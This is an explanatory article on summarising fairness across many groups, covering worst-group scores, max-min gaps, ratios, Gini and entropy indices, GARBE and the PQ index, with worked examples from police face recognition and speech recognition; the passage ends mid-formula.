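# Fairness metrics for many groups: when the worst-off subgroup and the average disagree

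## What is compared when a system is scored group by group?

A fairness metric for many groups summarises a list of scores, one for each group of people a system serves, so that a person can judge them. A speech recogniser that covers fifteen languages has fifteen error rates, and a face-search program tested on women and men from three ethnic groups has six. Engineers and auditors usually reduce the list to one figure: an average, the score of the worst-served group, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, or an inequality index borrowed from economics. These figures measure different things and can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

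The face-search software that British police use is a recent example of how an overall figure can hide differences between groups. Officers submit a photo of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces from the custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), at one setting the software found the right face in 99.0% of searches when the person was among the reference images. When the person was not there, it still returned a candidate in 2.7% of searches. This false positive rate was 0.04% for photos of white people and 9.9% for photos of Black women.

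A single fairness figure for many groups depends on what is measured inside each group, how people are divided into groups, and how the groups' scores are combined. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call the score computed inside one group the *base metric*, and a number computed from all the groups' scores a *meta-metric*. *Summary metric* is a plainer name for a meta-metric. A *partition* divides the population into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one.

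### The score inside one group

A base metric can be any measure of how well a system works. If a program labels 180 of a group's 200 messages correctly, its accuracy for that group is 90%. The choice of metric can change which group is considered worst served. In the police test, at the same setting, the rate of finding the right face ranged only from 98.6% for white women to 99.6% for Asian men. By that metric, the software works about equally well for every group, with white women slightly worse served than the rest. When the base metric is false positives, Black women are the worst served by a wide margin.

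The threshold is also part of the base metric. The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and the threshold determines which candidates officers see. The figures above are for a threshold of 0.8. At 0.9, there were no false positives for any group, but the software found the right face less often. The worst-served group was now Black men, for whom it found the right face 83.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% for Asian men. At 0.7, the false-positive rate was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for white men.

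It is hard to say which of these rows describes actual policing. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs' council would disclose the current threshold. The government has since promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

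Accuracy is a common base metric, but it can mislead because it combines opposite kinds of mistakes. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports results for a content-moderation system on 790 test items in three groups: Vietnamese, English, and language unknown. Accuracy differed by at most 3.5 points across the groups. However, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged was 8 points higher for the unknown-language group than for English, while the share of harmful items missed was highest for Vietnamese. The numbers are tiny (the unknown-language group had only 12 harmless items, two of them wrongly flagged) and neither gap is statistically significant, so the results only illustrate how accuracy can behave.

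Two base metrics recur throughout the evidence on language and speech. *Word error rate* (WER), the standard metric for speech recognition, is the number of wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions) in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Lower is better. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a speaker with an accent influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, said "the salt shaker is empty", and a recent system transcribed it as "the sword sheikah is empty". Two of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 40%.

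WER can exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words nobody said. When a speaker with a Cantonese accent read "everyone has the right to a nationality", one system produced "every one has to wai t t t snr t". Counted by hand, that is six substitutions and three insertions against seven spoken words, or 129%. The rate can be even higher for a whole language. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on telephone conversations in 15 Indian languages and found one with a WER of 295.9% on Gujarati. A single group with a rate that high will dominate any average that includes it.

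*F1* is used for tasks in which a system must pick out one kind of case, such as abusive messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive messages that the system flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. If a system flags 100 messages, 80 of which are abusive, and misses another 40 abusive messages, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

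F1 depends on how common abusive messages are in a group, so two groups can get different scores even when the system's error rates are the same for both. Suppose a system catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in each group. If half of the first group's messages are abusive, its F1 is 0.84. If a tenth of the second group's messages are abusive, its F1 is 0.59.

Much of the fairness literature is about which rates should be equal across groups. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group, regardless of the true answers for its members. *Equalized odds* requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates in every group. According to Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, no informative system can satisfy both when the true answer is "yes" more often in one group than in another. This debate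 is about the base metric, which is calculated separately for each group. Even after choosing one, an evaluator may still have ten or a hundred rates to summarise.

### Sorting people into groups

If a thousand users are split into 700 speakers of Hindi, 200 of Tamil and 100 of Maithili, the groups form a partition as long as each user belongs to exactly one. The groups in real evaluations often don't form a partition. In the police test, 24 of the 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity and appear in none of the ethnic groups for which the laboratory published rates. When a group has too few members to measure, evaluators sometimes merge it with others. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) allows an "other" category for such merged groups, but concedes that it marginalises the identities of the people in it.

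Users of systems that handle speech or text are usually grouped by language, variety or region, and people tend to conflate the three.

Language is usually the coarsest grouping. Sarvam Audio, the strongest system overall in the *Voice of India* test, had a word error rate (WER) of 5.0 on Hindi and 24.8 on Maithili.

A variety is a form of a language that a group of speakers uses. The term covers both dialects and national standards such as General American English. Some varieties belong to a place. The Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026) describes the linguist Li-Fang Lai's work on Appalachian English, in which a speech recogniser got fewer vowels right for speakers from eastern Tennessee than for speakers from central Pennsylvania. Others, such as African American Vernacular English, belong to a community spread over many places.

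Region is where people live or come from. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers on fourteen English accents. Their labels can combine several levels, as in en_GB_SCT, which stands for English, Great Britain and Scottish. A country label can cover a narrower group than its name suggests. For example, most speakers in their South African group had Zulu as their primary language, and few had Afrikaans.

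The same person can fall into quite different groups depending on which of these an evaluator picks. Bhogale and colleagues list Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi among their fifteen languages, but when a speech system had no setting for them, the testers set it to Hindi, following the classification in India's 2011 census. Who gets to decide that Bhojpuri is a kind of Hindi is disputed. Language and region also stop matching when people move. The best system had a WER of 17.2 on Chhattisgarhi overall, but leading systems had WERs of 55 to 65 for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, far to the south.

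### From many scores to one number

Suppose a voice assistant has 1,000 users. It understands 95% of requests from the 900 who speak the standard variety, 90% from 80 speakers of a regional variety, and 60% from 20 speakers of a minority language. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the common summaries come out like this:

| Summary metric | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Mean over all 1,000 users | 93.9% |
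| Macro average | Mean of the three group scores, each counting once | 81.7% |
| Worst-group score | Score of the group the system serves worst | 60% |
| Max-min gap | Best group's score minus the worst group's | 35 points |

With an error rate such as word error rate (WER), where lower is better, the worst group has the highest number, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

"Overall accuracy" usually means the pooled average, which small groups barely affect. Metzger and colleagues make this complaint about speech benchmarks. In VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. If a new system's word error rate on those 29 hours rose by 30 points and nothing else changed, the rate for the whole collection would rise by about half a point.

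With only two groups, the difference between their scores fully describes how far apart they are. Common measures of spread are multiples of that difference. For instance, the average distance from the mean is half of it. There is no disagreement about which groups to compare, although one system may have a smaller difference than another and still score lower for the worse-off group.

With three or more groups, the worst-group score and the max-min gap no longer determine how the remaining groups fare. A system that scores 90, 90 and 60 on three groups has the same worst-group score (60) and max-min gap (30) as one that scores 90, 60 and 60, though the second serves two groups badly and the first only one. The macro average is 80 for the first system and 70 for the second, but it would also be 80 for a system that scored 80 on every group. Comparing every pair of groups takes 45 comparisons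 for ten groups and 4,950 for a hundred.

Methods built for two groups don't settle how to compare many. Lum and colleagues found that many papers on group fairness assume exactly two groups, one privileged and one unprivileged, and that most of the software tools they reviewed could handle only two. Papers that did report many groups tended to present a bar chart or table and leave readers to interpret it, which is workable for one system but unworkable for a developer choosing among hundreds of candidates.

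One approach is to reduce many groups to two. Metzger and colleagues do this by comparing standard English with whichever minority accent has the highest average word error rate in each dataset. This is sensible for their purpose, but any rule for choosing the pair is already a summary metric, and a different rule would give a different gap.

The accent figures from Beck and colleagues show that the choice of comparison can change which system looks better. They include two versions of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, Large v2 and Large v3, tested on recordings that the same software had cut into segments. Version 2 has the lower WER on seven of the fourteen accents, version 3 on six, and they tie on Welsh English. Counting accents therefore favours version 2, but version 3 has the better macro average (15.0 against 16.0), the better worst-group score (20.1 against 33.0) and the smaller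 max-min gap (12.0 points against 23.7). Version 3 leads on these three measures only because version 2 did very badly on Indian English. Without that accent, version 2 leads on all three.

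## What do gaps, averages and inequality indices each measure?

One accent out of fourteen reversed the comparison between the two versions of Whisper, because a single group can greatly change the macro average, the worst-group score and the max-min gap. Other formulas are less sensitive to a single group, so the choice of formula can determine which system ranks higher.

K is the number of groups, Y₁ to Y_K are their scores, and Ȳ is the mean of those scores, counting each group once. Lum and colleagues sort measures of disparity into an *extremum* type, which depends on the groups with the most extreme scores, and a *variability* type, which depends on all the groups. The table uses their formulas and adds the worst-group score and the Gini coefficient. It assumes scores are percentages and higher is better. "Abs" means the size of a difference, ignoring its sign, and Σ means a sum over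 groups.

| Summary metric | Formula | Range | Groups that can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group score | min Y | 0 to 100 | The lowest |
| Max-min difference (gap) | max Y − min Y | 0 to 100 points | The highest and the lowest |
| Max-min ratio | max Y ÷ min Y | 1 to infinity | The highest and the lowest |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max abs(Yₖ − Ȳ) | 0 to just under 100 points | One outlying group, and the rest slightly, through Ȳ |
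| Mean absolute deviation | Σ abs(Yₖ − Ȳ) ÷ K | 0 to 50 points | All |
| Variance | Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² ÷ (K − 1) | 0 upwards, in squared points | All |
| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) ÷ (2K²Ȳ) | 0 to (K − 1)/K | All |
| Generalized entropy index, α not 0 or 1 | Σ [(Yₖ/Ȳ)^α − 1] ÷ (Kα(α − 1)) | 0 to (K − 1)/2 when α = 2 | All |

### What each formula responds to

The worst-group score measures how well the system serves its worst-off group, not how unequal the groups are. A system that scores 60 for every group gets the same worst-group score as one that scores 60 for one group and 99 for the rest.

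The gap and the ratio compare the same two groups, but two pairs of scores can have the same ratio and different gaps. Scores of 90 and 60 have a ratio of 1.5, as do scores of 45 and 30, but the gap is 30 points for the first pair and 15 for the second.

The largest deviation depends on which average it is measured from. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted average and lets the auditor choose the weights, which can be population shares or equal for all groups. The group farthest from the average may be the best-served one. With scores of 90, 60, 60 and 60, for example, the mean is 67.5 and the group at 90 is farthest from it. The paper also proposes a version based on conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, that averages over a chosen share of the largest deviations instead of taking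 only the largest.

Mean absolute deviation and variance use every group, but they treat a group above the mean exactly like a group the same distance below it. The two systems from the end of the last section scored 90, 90 and 60, and 90, 60 and 60. Both have a variance of 300 and a mean absolute deviation of 13.3, although the first serves one group badly and the second serves two badly. Lum and colleagues found no paper or toolkit that used the variance for this purpose. They added it because it is possible to calculate and subtract the amount by which small samples inflate it.

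The Gini coefficient averages the absolute differences between all pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself, and divides by twice the mean. It therefore has no units, and doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It is 0.083 for the system above that scores 90, 90, 60 and 0.095 for the one that scores 90, 60, 60. Its maximum depends on the number of groups. With four groups it is 0.75, reached when one group has the entire total. Some evaluators multiply by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of groups, so that the maximum becomes 1. This raises every value by a third with four groups and doubles it with two, so Gini figures from different reports aren't comparable until one knows which version each used.

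The generalized entropy index is a family of indices, one for each value of α, computed from each group's score divided by the mean. A large α gives more weight to groups far above the mean, and a small α to groups far below it. The documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, lists three special cases: α = 0 is the mean log deviation, α = 1 is the Theil index (both familiar from income statistics), and α = 2, the toolkit's default, is half the squared coefficient of variation, or (standard deviation ÷ mean)² ÷ 2. The standard deviation here is computed by dividing by K, not K − 1. When the index is computed over individual people instead of groups, it splits exactly into a within-group part and a between-group part.

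### Three systems and four groups

Suppose a service has four groups of 700, 200, 80 and 20 users, and a developer must choose among three systems with these accuracies:

| Group size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 92 | 84 | 70 |
| 200 | 90 | 82 | 70 |
| 80 | 88 | 80 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 72 | 70 |

The pooled average for A is 0.70 × 92 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.08 × 88 + 0.02 × 60 = 64.40 + 18.00 + 7.04 + 1.20 = 90.64. The macro average is (92 + 90 + 88 + 60) ÷ 4 = 82.5. The worst-group score is 60, the gap is 92 − 60 = 32 points, and the ratio is 92 ÷ 60 = 1.53.

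The four groups lie 9.5, 7.5 and 5.5 points above the mean and 22.5 points below it. The largest deviation is 22.5, and the mean absolute deviation is 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25. The squared deviations are 90.25, 56.25, 30.25 and 506.25, which add up to 683, so the variance is 683 ÷ 3 = 227.7. The lowest group, which has 20 people, accounts for about three quarters of that sum of squares.

For the Gini coefficient, the six pairwise differences between groups are 2, 4, 32, 2, 30 and 28, which add up to 98. The formula counts each pair twice, so the coefficient is 196 ÷ (2 × 16 × 82.5) = 0.074. For the entropy index with α = 2, the variance with K in the denominator is 683 ÷ 4 = 170.75, and the index is half of 170.75 ÷ 82.5², or 0.0125.

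The same steps for B and C give:

| Summary metric | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 90.64 | 83.04 | 70 | A |
| Macro average | 82.5 | 79.5 | 70 | A |
| Worst-group score | 60 | 72 | 70 | B |
| Max-min gap | 32 | 12 | 0 | C |
| Max-min ratio | 1.53 | 1.17 | 1 | C |
| Largest deviation | 22.5 | 7.5 | 0 | C |
| Mean absolute deviation | 11.25 | 3.75 | 0 | C |
| Variance | 227.7 | 27.7 | 0 | C |
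| Gini coefficient | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0 | C |
| Entropy index, α = 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0016 | 0 | C |

Each of the three systems is the best by some reasonable measure. A has the highest pooled and macro averages, but the smallest group affects the two differently. Its 20 people contribute 1.2 points to A's pooled average. If A failed on all their requests, its pooled average would be 89.44, still well above B's. The macro average is more sensitive to the smallest group's score, and B's would be higher than A's if A's score for that group fell below 48.

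C comes first on all seven measures of disparity because they reach their minimum whenever the scores are equal, however low the scores are. Nobody in the three larger groups would choose C over A or B, and the smallest group does better under B than under C. The measures don't determine whether C is the fairest of the three.

If a developer measures deviations from the pooled average instead of the macro average, A's largest deviation grows from 22.5 to 30.64 points and B's from 7.5 to 11.04. A's is still larger than B's in this example, but deviations from the two averages aren't interchangeable.

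### One group far behind, or two groups slightly less far behind

In the first example, all the disparity measures rank the systems in the same order, C, B, A, but they don't always agree. Suppose two new systems are tested on four groups of equal size. D scores 80, 80, 80 and 60, and E scores 80, 80, 62 and 62. Because the groups are equal in size, each system's pooled and macro averages are the same.

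| Summary metric | D | E | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 71 | D |
| Worst-group score | 60 | 62 | E |
| Max-min gap | 20 | 18 | E |
| Max-min ratio | 1.33 | 1.29 | E |
| Largest deviation | 15 | 9 | E |
| Mean absolute deviation | 7.5 | 9 | D |
| Variance | 100 | 108 | D |
| Gini coefficient | 0.050 | 0.063 | D |
| Entropy index, α = 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0080 | D |

D's variance is (25 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 3 = 100. In E every group is 9 points from the mean of 71, so the variance is 4 × 81 ÷ 3 = 108. Three pairs of groups in D differ by 20 points, so its Gini coefficient is (2 × 3 × 20) ÷ (2 × 16 × 75) = 0.050. Four pairs in E differ by 18 points, so its Gini coefficient is (2 × 4 × 18) ÷ (2 × 16 × 71) = 0.063.

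E is better on the extremum measures and D on the variability measures, which exactly matches the distinction Lum and colleagues draw. Going from D to E, the last group gains 2 points and the third loses 18. The third group's loss doesn't affect the gap, because that group falls only to the new minimum, but both changes affect the variability measures.

The variability measures can also disagree with one another. If E's two lower groups scored 63 instead of 62, its variance would be 96.3, lower than D's, but D would still have the lower mean absolute deviation (7.5 against 8.5), Gini coefficient (0.050 against 0.059) and entropy index. Variance squares each group's distance from the mean, so D's one distant group raises it sharply. When two systems are this close, a ranking by any one of these measures is fragile, and a reader can learn more from the four scores.

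### Scoring errors instead of accuracies

An accuracy of 98% is equivalent to an error rate of 2%. Some summaries have the same value whether an evaluator uses accuracy or error rate. These are the gap, the largest deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the variance, which depend only on differences between scores. Accuracies of 99% and 98% differ by one percentage point, and so do the corresponding error rates of 1% and 2%.

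The ratio and the two inequality indices divide by a score or a mean, so their values depend on whether they are computed from error rates or accuracies. If two groups have error rates of 1% and 2%, the max-min ratio is 2. Their accuracies are 99% and 98%, which give a ratio of 1.01, so the same results can look like a serious disparity or like none.

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, examined a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, comparing eight groups defined by gender and race. They divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so 1 means equality and 0 is the worst possible value. The model wrongly predicted failure for 0.24% of the Asian women who passed and 6.53% of the Black men who passed. That ratio is about 0.037, and they concluded that the model fails to treat the groups equally.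 However, the model correctly identified 99.76% of the successful Asian women and 93.47% of the successful Black men, and the ratio of those rates is 0.937. The ratio therefore depends on whether errors or correct predictions are compared, while the difference is 6.3 points either way.

The Gini coefficient for errors exactly equals the coefficient for accuracies multiplied by (mean accuracy ÷ mean error), because the differences between groups are the same for both and only the mean in the denominator changes. For system A that is 0.074 × 82.5 ÷ 17.5 = 0.35. The multiplier grows with mean accuracy, so the same Gini coefficient for accuracies gives a higher one for errors when a system is better on average.

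Computing the Gini coefficient from error rates instead of scores can also change the ranking. On scores, the system with 90, 90 and 60 has a lower coefficient than the one with 90, 60 and 60. The first system's error rates are 10, 10 and 40, which give a coefficient of 0.333, and the second's are 10, 40 and 40, which give 0.222. The second system therefore ranks as fairer on errors, although it serves two groups badly.

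D and E also trade places under the generalized entropy index with α = 2. D is better when the index is computed on accuracies (0.0067 against 0.0080), but E is better when it is computed on errors (0.048 against 0.060). With α = 0, D is narrowly ahead again on errors (0.0499 against 0.0506), so the ranking can depend on a default setting, which few readers would guess from the words "entropy index" in a report.

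There is a good argument for computing relative measures from errors when each error does harm, as a false match by police does. A group with a 2% error rate suffers twice as many harms per search as a group with 1%, but the ratio of their accuracies is near 1 and hides this. However, a relative measure of errors can make a better system look more unequal. Suppose one system has accuracies of 99% and 98% for two groups, and another has 80% and 75%. The first is better for both groups and has the smaller gap, but the Gini coefficient of its errors is 0.167, three times the other system's 0.056.

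The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms, drafted a report on how to summarise differences between groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, one challenge was to avoid making an algorithm with near-zero error for one group and low error for another look worse than one that is less accurate for both groups.

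The gap and the Gini coefficient ranked models differently in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), which tested whether AI models that accept images could tell if two photos showed the same person. The paper compared the *false match rate*, the share of pairs of different people that a model accepts as the same person, across four ethnic groups. At the threshold where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs at the same rate, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest gap of all the models, 2 points, but a higher Gini coefficient (0.092) than Qwen2-VL-2B (0.059). FaceLLM-8B is wrong about one time in twenty at that threshold, and Qwen2-VL-2B about a third of the time. Öztürk and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that the gap grows with the overall error rate, while the Gini coefficient measures relative inequality.

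Which of two disparities is larger can depend on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC 19795, part 10, 2024) gives one example in which a system fails to recognise two groups 10% and 20% of the time, and another in which two groups have false match rates of 1% and 3%. The first disparity is larger as a difference (10 points against 2), but the second is larger as a ratio (a factor of 3 against 2). The standard allows either measure when there are two groups.

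### When the best group has almost no errors

Ratios of error rates can also fall while errors become more common. In the British police test, Black women's false positive rate was about 250 times that of white people at a threshold of 0.8, but only 8.5 times that of white men at 0.7. The ratio makes the lower threshold look far more equal, even though officers using it would see a wrong face in most searches for Black women who are not in the database. At 0.9, no group had any false positives, so the ratio is undefined.

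The max-min ratio is unstable because it divides by the smallest rate, which is often estimated from the least data. Face-recognition evaluators often divide the worst group's error rate by the *geometric mean* of all the groups' rates instead, which is the K-th root of the product of the K rates. Suppose four groups have error rates of 0.01%, 1%, 1% and 2%. The max-min ratio is 200. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 2, or 0.376, and the worst group's rate is 5.3 times that. If the best group's rate is halved to 0.005%, the max-min ratio doubles to 400, while the new measure rises only to 6.3. With K groups, halving the best group's rate multiplies the new measure by the K-th root of 2, an increase of about 1.4% for fifty groups.

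The geometric mean only partly fixes the problem. If any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined, as with the max-min ratio. Öztürk and colleagues found that at strict thresholds both ratios rose sharply and often became undefined. An arithmetic mean would avoid this, but groups with high rates dominate it, so it can't show how much lower the other groups' rates are.

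NIST's 2022 draft identified the ratio to the geometric mean as the leading candidate. Biometric Update reported that nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for the *false non-match rate*, the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm rejects. Scores for the false match rate ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The vendor Corsight AI announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white test groups. But over all of NIST's groups, it scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches, so at least one group's false match rate was about twenty times the geometric mean.

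NIST has since declined to settle on one number. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tables, last updated in March 2025, give several summaries of the false match rate for each algorithm, over fifty groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes). They are:

- the best and worst group's rates
- the ratio of worst to best
- the ratio of the worst to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean
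- the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale
- the Gini coefficient

The tables for false non-matches use the same summaries, but compare only regions of birth. NIST describes its Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the usual halving. If NIST calculated it that way, its values are twice those from the formula above.

For more than two groups, the ISO/IEC standard offers two optional measures, the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the standard calls for reporting the differences and ratios between error rates but prescribes no single fairness score.

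### GARBE

Face recognition has two base metrics, the false match rate and the false non-match rate, and a stricter threshold lowers the first but raises the second. A single fairness score has to combine the disparities in both. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, compared two existing proposals for such a score using the error rates of 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups, then proposed their own.

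The first proposal, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, takes the max-min gap for each kind of error, averages the two gaps with weights α and 1 − α, and subtracts the result from 1. This α is different from the one in the entropy index. The second, NIST's Inequity Rate, takes the max-min ratio for each kind of error, raises one to the power α and the other to 1 − α, and multiplies them.

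The first proposal, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, can give a high score despite a large disparity in false matches. One algorithm in the data had false non-match rates from 1.29% to 6.54% and false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%. With α = 0.5, it scores about 0.974. The 5.25-point gap in false non-matches accounts for about 99% of the deduction from 1. The fifty-fold disparity in false matches, the errors that get people wrongly arrested, accounts for about 1%. Howard and colleagues found that α has to exceed 0.99 before false matches carry half the weight, and that over 95% of algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1. The same algorithm's Inequity Rate is √(50 × 5.07), or about 16. This measure reflects both disparities, but it has no upper limit and fails when any group has no errors.

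Their alternative is the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE:

GARBE = α × G(false match rates) + (1 − α) × G(false non-match rates)

Here G is the Gini coefficient with the K/(K − 1) correction, so GARBE runs from 0, when all groups have equal rates, to 1, when a single group has all the errors. G divides by the mean, which puts the two error types on the same scale. Across the 126 algorithms, GARBE with α = 0.5 ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) applies the same formula to speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker.

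Howard and colleagues judged the three measures by whether both error types contribute sensibly, whether the scale has recognisable endpoints, and whether the measure works when a group has no errors. Only GARBE met all three criteria, which concern how readable a measure is and don't test whether it ranks systems well. Because GARBE is a relative measure of error rates, an algorithm can reduce every group's errors and still get a worse score if it reduces the best group's errors most, as described above. GARBE is also undefined when no group has any errors of one type, as at the police software's 0.9 threshold.

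Howard and colleagues recognised that equality alone is a poor goal, since an algorithm that rejected every pair of photos would have equal error rates for everyone. They plotted GARBE against the overall false non-match rate and kept only the algorithms that no other beat on both, which left nine of the 126. Among the most accurate of these, one had an overall rate of about 0.22% and a GARBE of about 0.54, and another had a rate of about 0.38% and a GARBE of about 0.37. Howard and colleagues suggest presenting that trade-off to the system's designers.

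### The PQ index

A newer proposal borrows from signal processing. A list of numbers is *sparse* when a few large entries make up most of the total, and sparsity is in this sense a kind of inequality. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, suggest replacing the max-min gap in standard fairness metrics with a sparsity measure called the PQ index. For non-negative scores it is

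PQ = 1 − K^(1/q − 1/p) × ‖Y‖ₚ ÷ ‖Y‖_q, with 0 < p < q,

where ‖Y‖ₚ means the p-th root of the sum of the scores' p-th powers. It is 0 when all groups have the same score and reaches its maximum, 1 − K^(1/q − 1/p), when only one group has a score above zero.

Sheng and colleagues use p = 1 and q = 2 for all their main results, which simplifies the PQ index to 1 minus the mean score divided by the square root of the mean squared score. That equals 1 − 1/√(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation. The entropy index with α = 2, which was already available in AIF360, is CV²/2. Both indices increase with CV and depend on nothing else, so they always rank systems in the same order. For D and E the PQ index is 0.0066 and 0.0079, almost the same as the entropy index.

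In experiments on simulated data, Sheng and colleagues held the largest difference between groups (the max-min gap) constant and added more groups in between, which lowered the PQ index. They also found that methods for reducing bias sometimes balanced the predictions for most groups but failed for a few, which raised the gap a lot and the PQ index only a little. With up to fifty groups in a census income dataset, some groups contained no examples of one of the outcomes. The gap then took extreme values, while the PQ index was steadier.

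They count this steadiness as an advantage, which it is when the extreme values come from tiny samples. But it can also hide a badly served group. System D has one group at 60 and three at 80, and a Gini coefficient of 0.050. With nineteen groups at 80 instead of three, the coefficient falls to 0.012, even though the worst group gets the same service and the gap is still 20 points. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that optimising for sparsity may underrepresent smaller or marginalised groups.

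### What the software computes by default

Many evaluators use whichever summary their software returns. In Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, the difference function returns the max-min gap by default. The ratio function returns the lowest score divided by the highest, the inverse of the ratio in the table above. In the documentation's example, a model selects 80% of women and 40% of men, which gives a difference of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.5. For rejections, at 20% and 60%, the ratio would be 0.33. An option called "to_overall" compares each group with the pooled score instead of with the other groups.

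Fairlearn's user guide, *Common fairness metrics*, warns against using a ratio of 0.8 as a general pass mark for fairness, as researchers often do. The threshold comes from US employment regulators, who treat a selection rate below four fifths of another group's as initial evidence of discrimination, and the guide says the rule is not valid outside that legal setting. The result can also depend on whether the ratio compares accuracies or error rates. System B's accuracies have a ratio of 72 ÷ 84 = 0.86, which is above 0.8, but its error rates have a ratio of 16 ÷ 28 = 0.57, which is below it.

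AIF360 offers the entropy index with α = 2, and Lum and colleagues report that LinkedIn's toolkit LiFT also uses economic inequality measures like this one. A team that switches from Fairlearn to either toolkit moves from an extremum measure to a variability measure, and would get the opposite answer for systems like D and E. The ranking toolkit FairRankTune makes the choice explicit by offering seven ways to combine groups' scores.

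Equalized odds involves two rates per group, so Fairlearn computes the max-min gap for true positive rates and for false positive rates, then returns the larger. The user guide demonstrates this on 18 made-up predictions for three groups, and the result is 1.0, the largest value possible. Calculating the gaps by hand gives 0.2 for true positive rates and 1.0 for false positive rates. The second gap comes from three of the 18 people. One group has two people whose true answer was "no", both wrongly flagged, and another has one such person, whom the model classified correctly.

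## How much of an unfairness index comes from differences between groups?

All the summaries above start from one score per group, so differences among the members of a group don't affect them. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) starts from individuals instead. It gives each person a number for how well the system's decision turned out for them and measures how unequal those numbers are across the whole population. It then splits the result into a part due to differences between group averages and a part due to differences within groups.

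### From decisions to benefits

Speicher and colleagues call each person's number a *benefit*. Suppose a bank's algorithm approves or refuses loans. Write 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", both for the decision and for what the applicant deserved. Their main benefit function is

benefit = decision − deserved decision + 1

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved loan gives 2, and a wrongful refusal gives 0. The formula adds 1 because the index can't use negative benefits. Speicher and colleagues assume that the label in the data correctly records what each person deserved. That is a strong assumption for some datasets. In the criminal-justice data they use, the label records whether police rearrested someone, not whether that person committed a crime.

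Other benefit functions correspond to familiar kinds of group fairness. If the benefit is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, a group's mean benefit is its accuracy. If the benefit is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the mean is the group's approval rate, which demographic parity requires to be equal across groups.

To measure inequality, Speicher and colleagues apply the generalized entropy index from the last section to the benefits of n people instead of the scores of K groups. They set α = 2 in all their experiments, which makes the index half the squared coefficient of variation. For benefits b with mean μ, the formula reduces to

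E(2) = (mean of b² ÷ μ² − 1) ÷ 2 = (mean of b² − μ²) ÷ 2μ² = variance ÷ 2μ²

### The split, on ten people

Speicher and colleagues illustrate their method with ten people in three groups and two classifiers. The table shows the decisions of Classifier 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved decision | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Actual decision | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
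| Benefit | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean benefit | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The ten benefits add up to 10, so their mean is 1. Their squares add up to 14, so the mean square is 1.4, the variance is 0.4 and the index is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2.

For any α, the index is exactly the sum of two parts:

within-group part = Σ (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)^α × E_g(α)

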